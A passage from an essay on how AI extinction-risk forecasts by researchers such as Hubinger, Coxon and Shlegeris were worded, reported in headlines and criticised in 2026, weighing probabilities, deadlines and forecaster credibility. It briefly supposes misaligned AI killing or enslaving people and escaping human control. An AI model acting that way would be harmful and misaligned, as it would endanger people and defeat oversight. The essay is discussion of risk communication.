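That claim has a probability, a time period and a symbol showing that 10% is a minimum. Few headlines included all three. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) had the probability but no period. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, kept the ten years but omitted "more than", though the article mentioned that Hubinger considered the current risks low. 650 KENI, an Alaskan radio station, replaced both the number and the decade with "soon" in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026).

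Three days after his post, Coxon gave his own estimate on the television show TMZ Live, saying there was a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies didn't get things in check. This was milder than what most people took his warning to be, and he had told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), that AI was safe to use today. TMZ still titled its write-up *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026), with a second headline that read "Here's How Much Time We Have!!!"

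If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, it comes to about 1% a year, or 4% by the end of 2030. On that assumption, Coxon's estimate implies a 96% chance that 2030 will pass without an extinction, although Forlini's headline contains the words "by 2030". The risk could well grow as AI improves, in which case less of the 10% would fall in the early years.

Hubinger's credibility should suffer less if no catastrophe happens by his date. Suppose he means 10%, and a fair listener starts out 50% confident that his estimates are reliable. If September 2036 arrives without a catastrophe, that confidence should fall only to about 47%, even if the alternative is that he is an alarmist whose "10%" events never happen. Yet critics attacked him within a week, before anyone could know whether he was wrong.

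### A number with nothing behind it

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objects to giving a number at all. He thinks that most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, will assume it is an expert estimate, like an epidemiologist's. Epidemiologists have past outbreaks, populations to study and well-tested biology, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold adds that Hubinger finished university in 2019. Gold accepts that AI is dangerous and would like insiders to explain how things could go wrong without "a made-up probability".

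Gold is right about how the number sounds. Hubinger did write "I personally think", but a job title can make a personal opinion look like a measurement. The ">" makes things worse, because someone who thought extinction 90% likely could truthfully have written ">10%" too. It also means the estimate can't be given a Brier score, which requires a specific probability.

But a forecaster who leaves out the number is still guessing, and readers can't tell what the guess is. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian at the CIA who had helped to write the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind. They had all agreed to the phrase, but their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. In September 2026 Paul Christiano used a similar phrase when he said he saw a "meaningful risk"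 of permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). A minister could take that to mean 2% in five years or 40% in one. Christiano's one-in-three estimate in November gave people a much more specific claim to dispute.

A better answer to Gold is to say where the number came from. After *AI 2027* appeared, a critic suggested that its opening page should have called the forecast the authors' best guess, made by using mathematics to combine "arbitrary intuitions". Lifland thought this was fairly reasonable except for the word "arbitrary". He had been reluctant to add stronger disclaimers because he feared readers would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, but he drafted one admitting that the forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgment. If it is true, a sentence such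 as "this is my own guess, and colleagues I respect would say anything from 1% to 50%" might do more good than a page of caveats.

Insiders' estimates also look more comparable than they are. Axios set Hubinger's estimate beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction and Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Only Hubinger's has a time limit, and things can go really badly without humans going extinct. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that these people agree or that one is twice as worried as another.

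### Objections that no probability could answer

Many attacks on Coxon and Hubinger had nothing to do with how they had stated the risk. Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer, was angry with both of them. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) confesses that as a first-year student he ran into a room where people were typing essays and announced, as a prank, that a virus was spreading through the computers. People screamed, pulled out cables and fled, and he couldn't calm them down. He concludes that the public has to trust technical experts, and that fear spread by those experts travels much faster than any evidence that follows.

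Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Coxon and Hubinger apparently believe what they wrote, but his story still illustrates a problem with corrections. A forecaster who alarms people with a deadline in September and gives the probability on television three days later can't expect everyone who saw the deadline to hear the probability.

Forlini complained that Coxon had been vague, offering no documents, no examples of negligence and no law he wanted passed. Coxon's critics attacked him for giving neither a number nor evidence, and Hubinger's critics also wanted evidence for the number he gave. Hubinger did make one claim that outsiders can follow up, that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic could publish a plan, and others could judge it, without anyone agreeing on a probability.

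Other critics attacked the speakers. The business professor Scott Galloway accused Coxon of catastrophizing and "techno-narcissism", which Coxon called fair. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, describes abuse and strange beliefs in the community around Yudkowsky and asks why the public should trust people who came out of it. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thought anxiety about AI was rational but called ten days of discussion "absurd and irresponsible". Someone who distrusts Hubinger because of his employer or his friends won't be reassured to learn that his estimate was well calibrated.

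Colleagues came to their defence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers do believe their technology could cause extinction and that the more senior ones are generally more worried. Fortune noted that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. This is good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately, but weaker evidence that those beliefs are right, since his colleagues work together and have heard the same arguments.

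### Too calm to be believed

Campaigners often worry that careful language won't get politicians to act. One has argued that overconfidence hurts credibility only with technical people, while the public and policymakers are who matter now. But David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who dismissed the warnings in 2025, were both policymakers. The worry is still partly justified, because "an 18% chance of AGI next year" sounds to many people like a reason to relax.

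In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris posted a response to the AI Futures Project's new forecast. He thought there was "maybe 20%" chance that within a year, misaligned AI would stop people from going about their lives normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a war. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, found this hard to reconcile with the dry qualifications around it. Wennerberg writes that if he believed there was such a chance of extinction next year, he would be out of his mind with fear and wouldn't be making charts. He thought Hubinger's post had the tone of someone sharing a fun fact. Members of the protest group Stop AI, who have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, are at least clearly sincere.

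Wennerberg, who doesn't accuse the researchers of lying, thinks they have trained themselves to stay calm so that they can think clearly, and that outsiders take the calm for insincerity. Many listeners probably do, but calm is a poor test of sincerity, because surgeons usually stay calm too when they tell a patient there is a 20% chance of dying during the operation.

Hubinger's post is the best evidence that a probability can get attention. Coxon's warning was already spreading, but Axios wrote that it became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it with his estimate. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A small probability of death frightens people when they compare it with risks they know, so a campaigner can state it honestly and then supply the comparison.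 This works less well for AGI's arrival date, because there is no familiar risk to compare it with.

Politicians also need to know what to do. Forlini's friend, an arts reporter, read the news and asked what she was supposed to do about the apocalypse. An if-then commitment comes closer to an answer because it specifies an action as well as a condition. A deadline or a probability wouldn't have answered her question.

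### Room to hide

A forecaster can also use probabilities to avoid ever being wrong. Ord's median date for AI's arrival is 2038, but he can't rule out its arriving within nine months, and a late arrival wouldn't surprise him. He has good reasons for this spread, but a charlatan could give the same one and claim to have foreseen whatever happened.

Outsiders can only slowly tell good forecasters from bad ones when both state probabilities. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance by the end of 2030, while another, who considers 2027 the most likely year, gives 18% and 54%. A listener who starts out trusting them equally should favour the cautious one by only 54 to 46 if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, and by 63 to 37 if it has not arrived by the end of 2030. Forecasters who had named only the year 2027 would have lost their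 audience by then, so stating probabilities gives both honest and bad forecasters time to be judged properly.

Forecasts best protect credibility when they fall due soon and leave people alive to check them. Hubinger's forecast runs to 2036, and nobody would survive to confirm it. Shlegeris's is much better because it falls due in November 2027 and includes wars and released bioweapons that many people would live through. If nothing of the kind happens, critics can hold his 20% forecast against him, though a fair critic would do so only a little.
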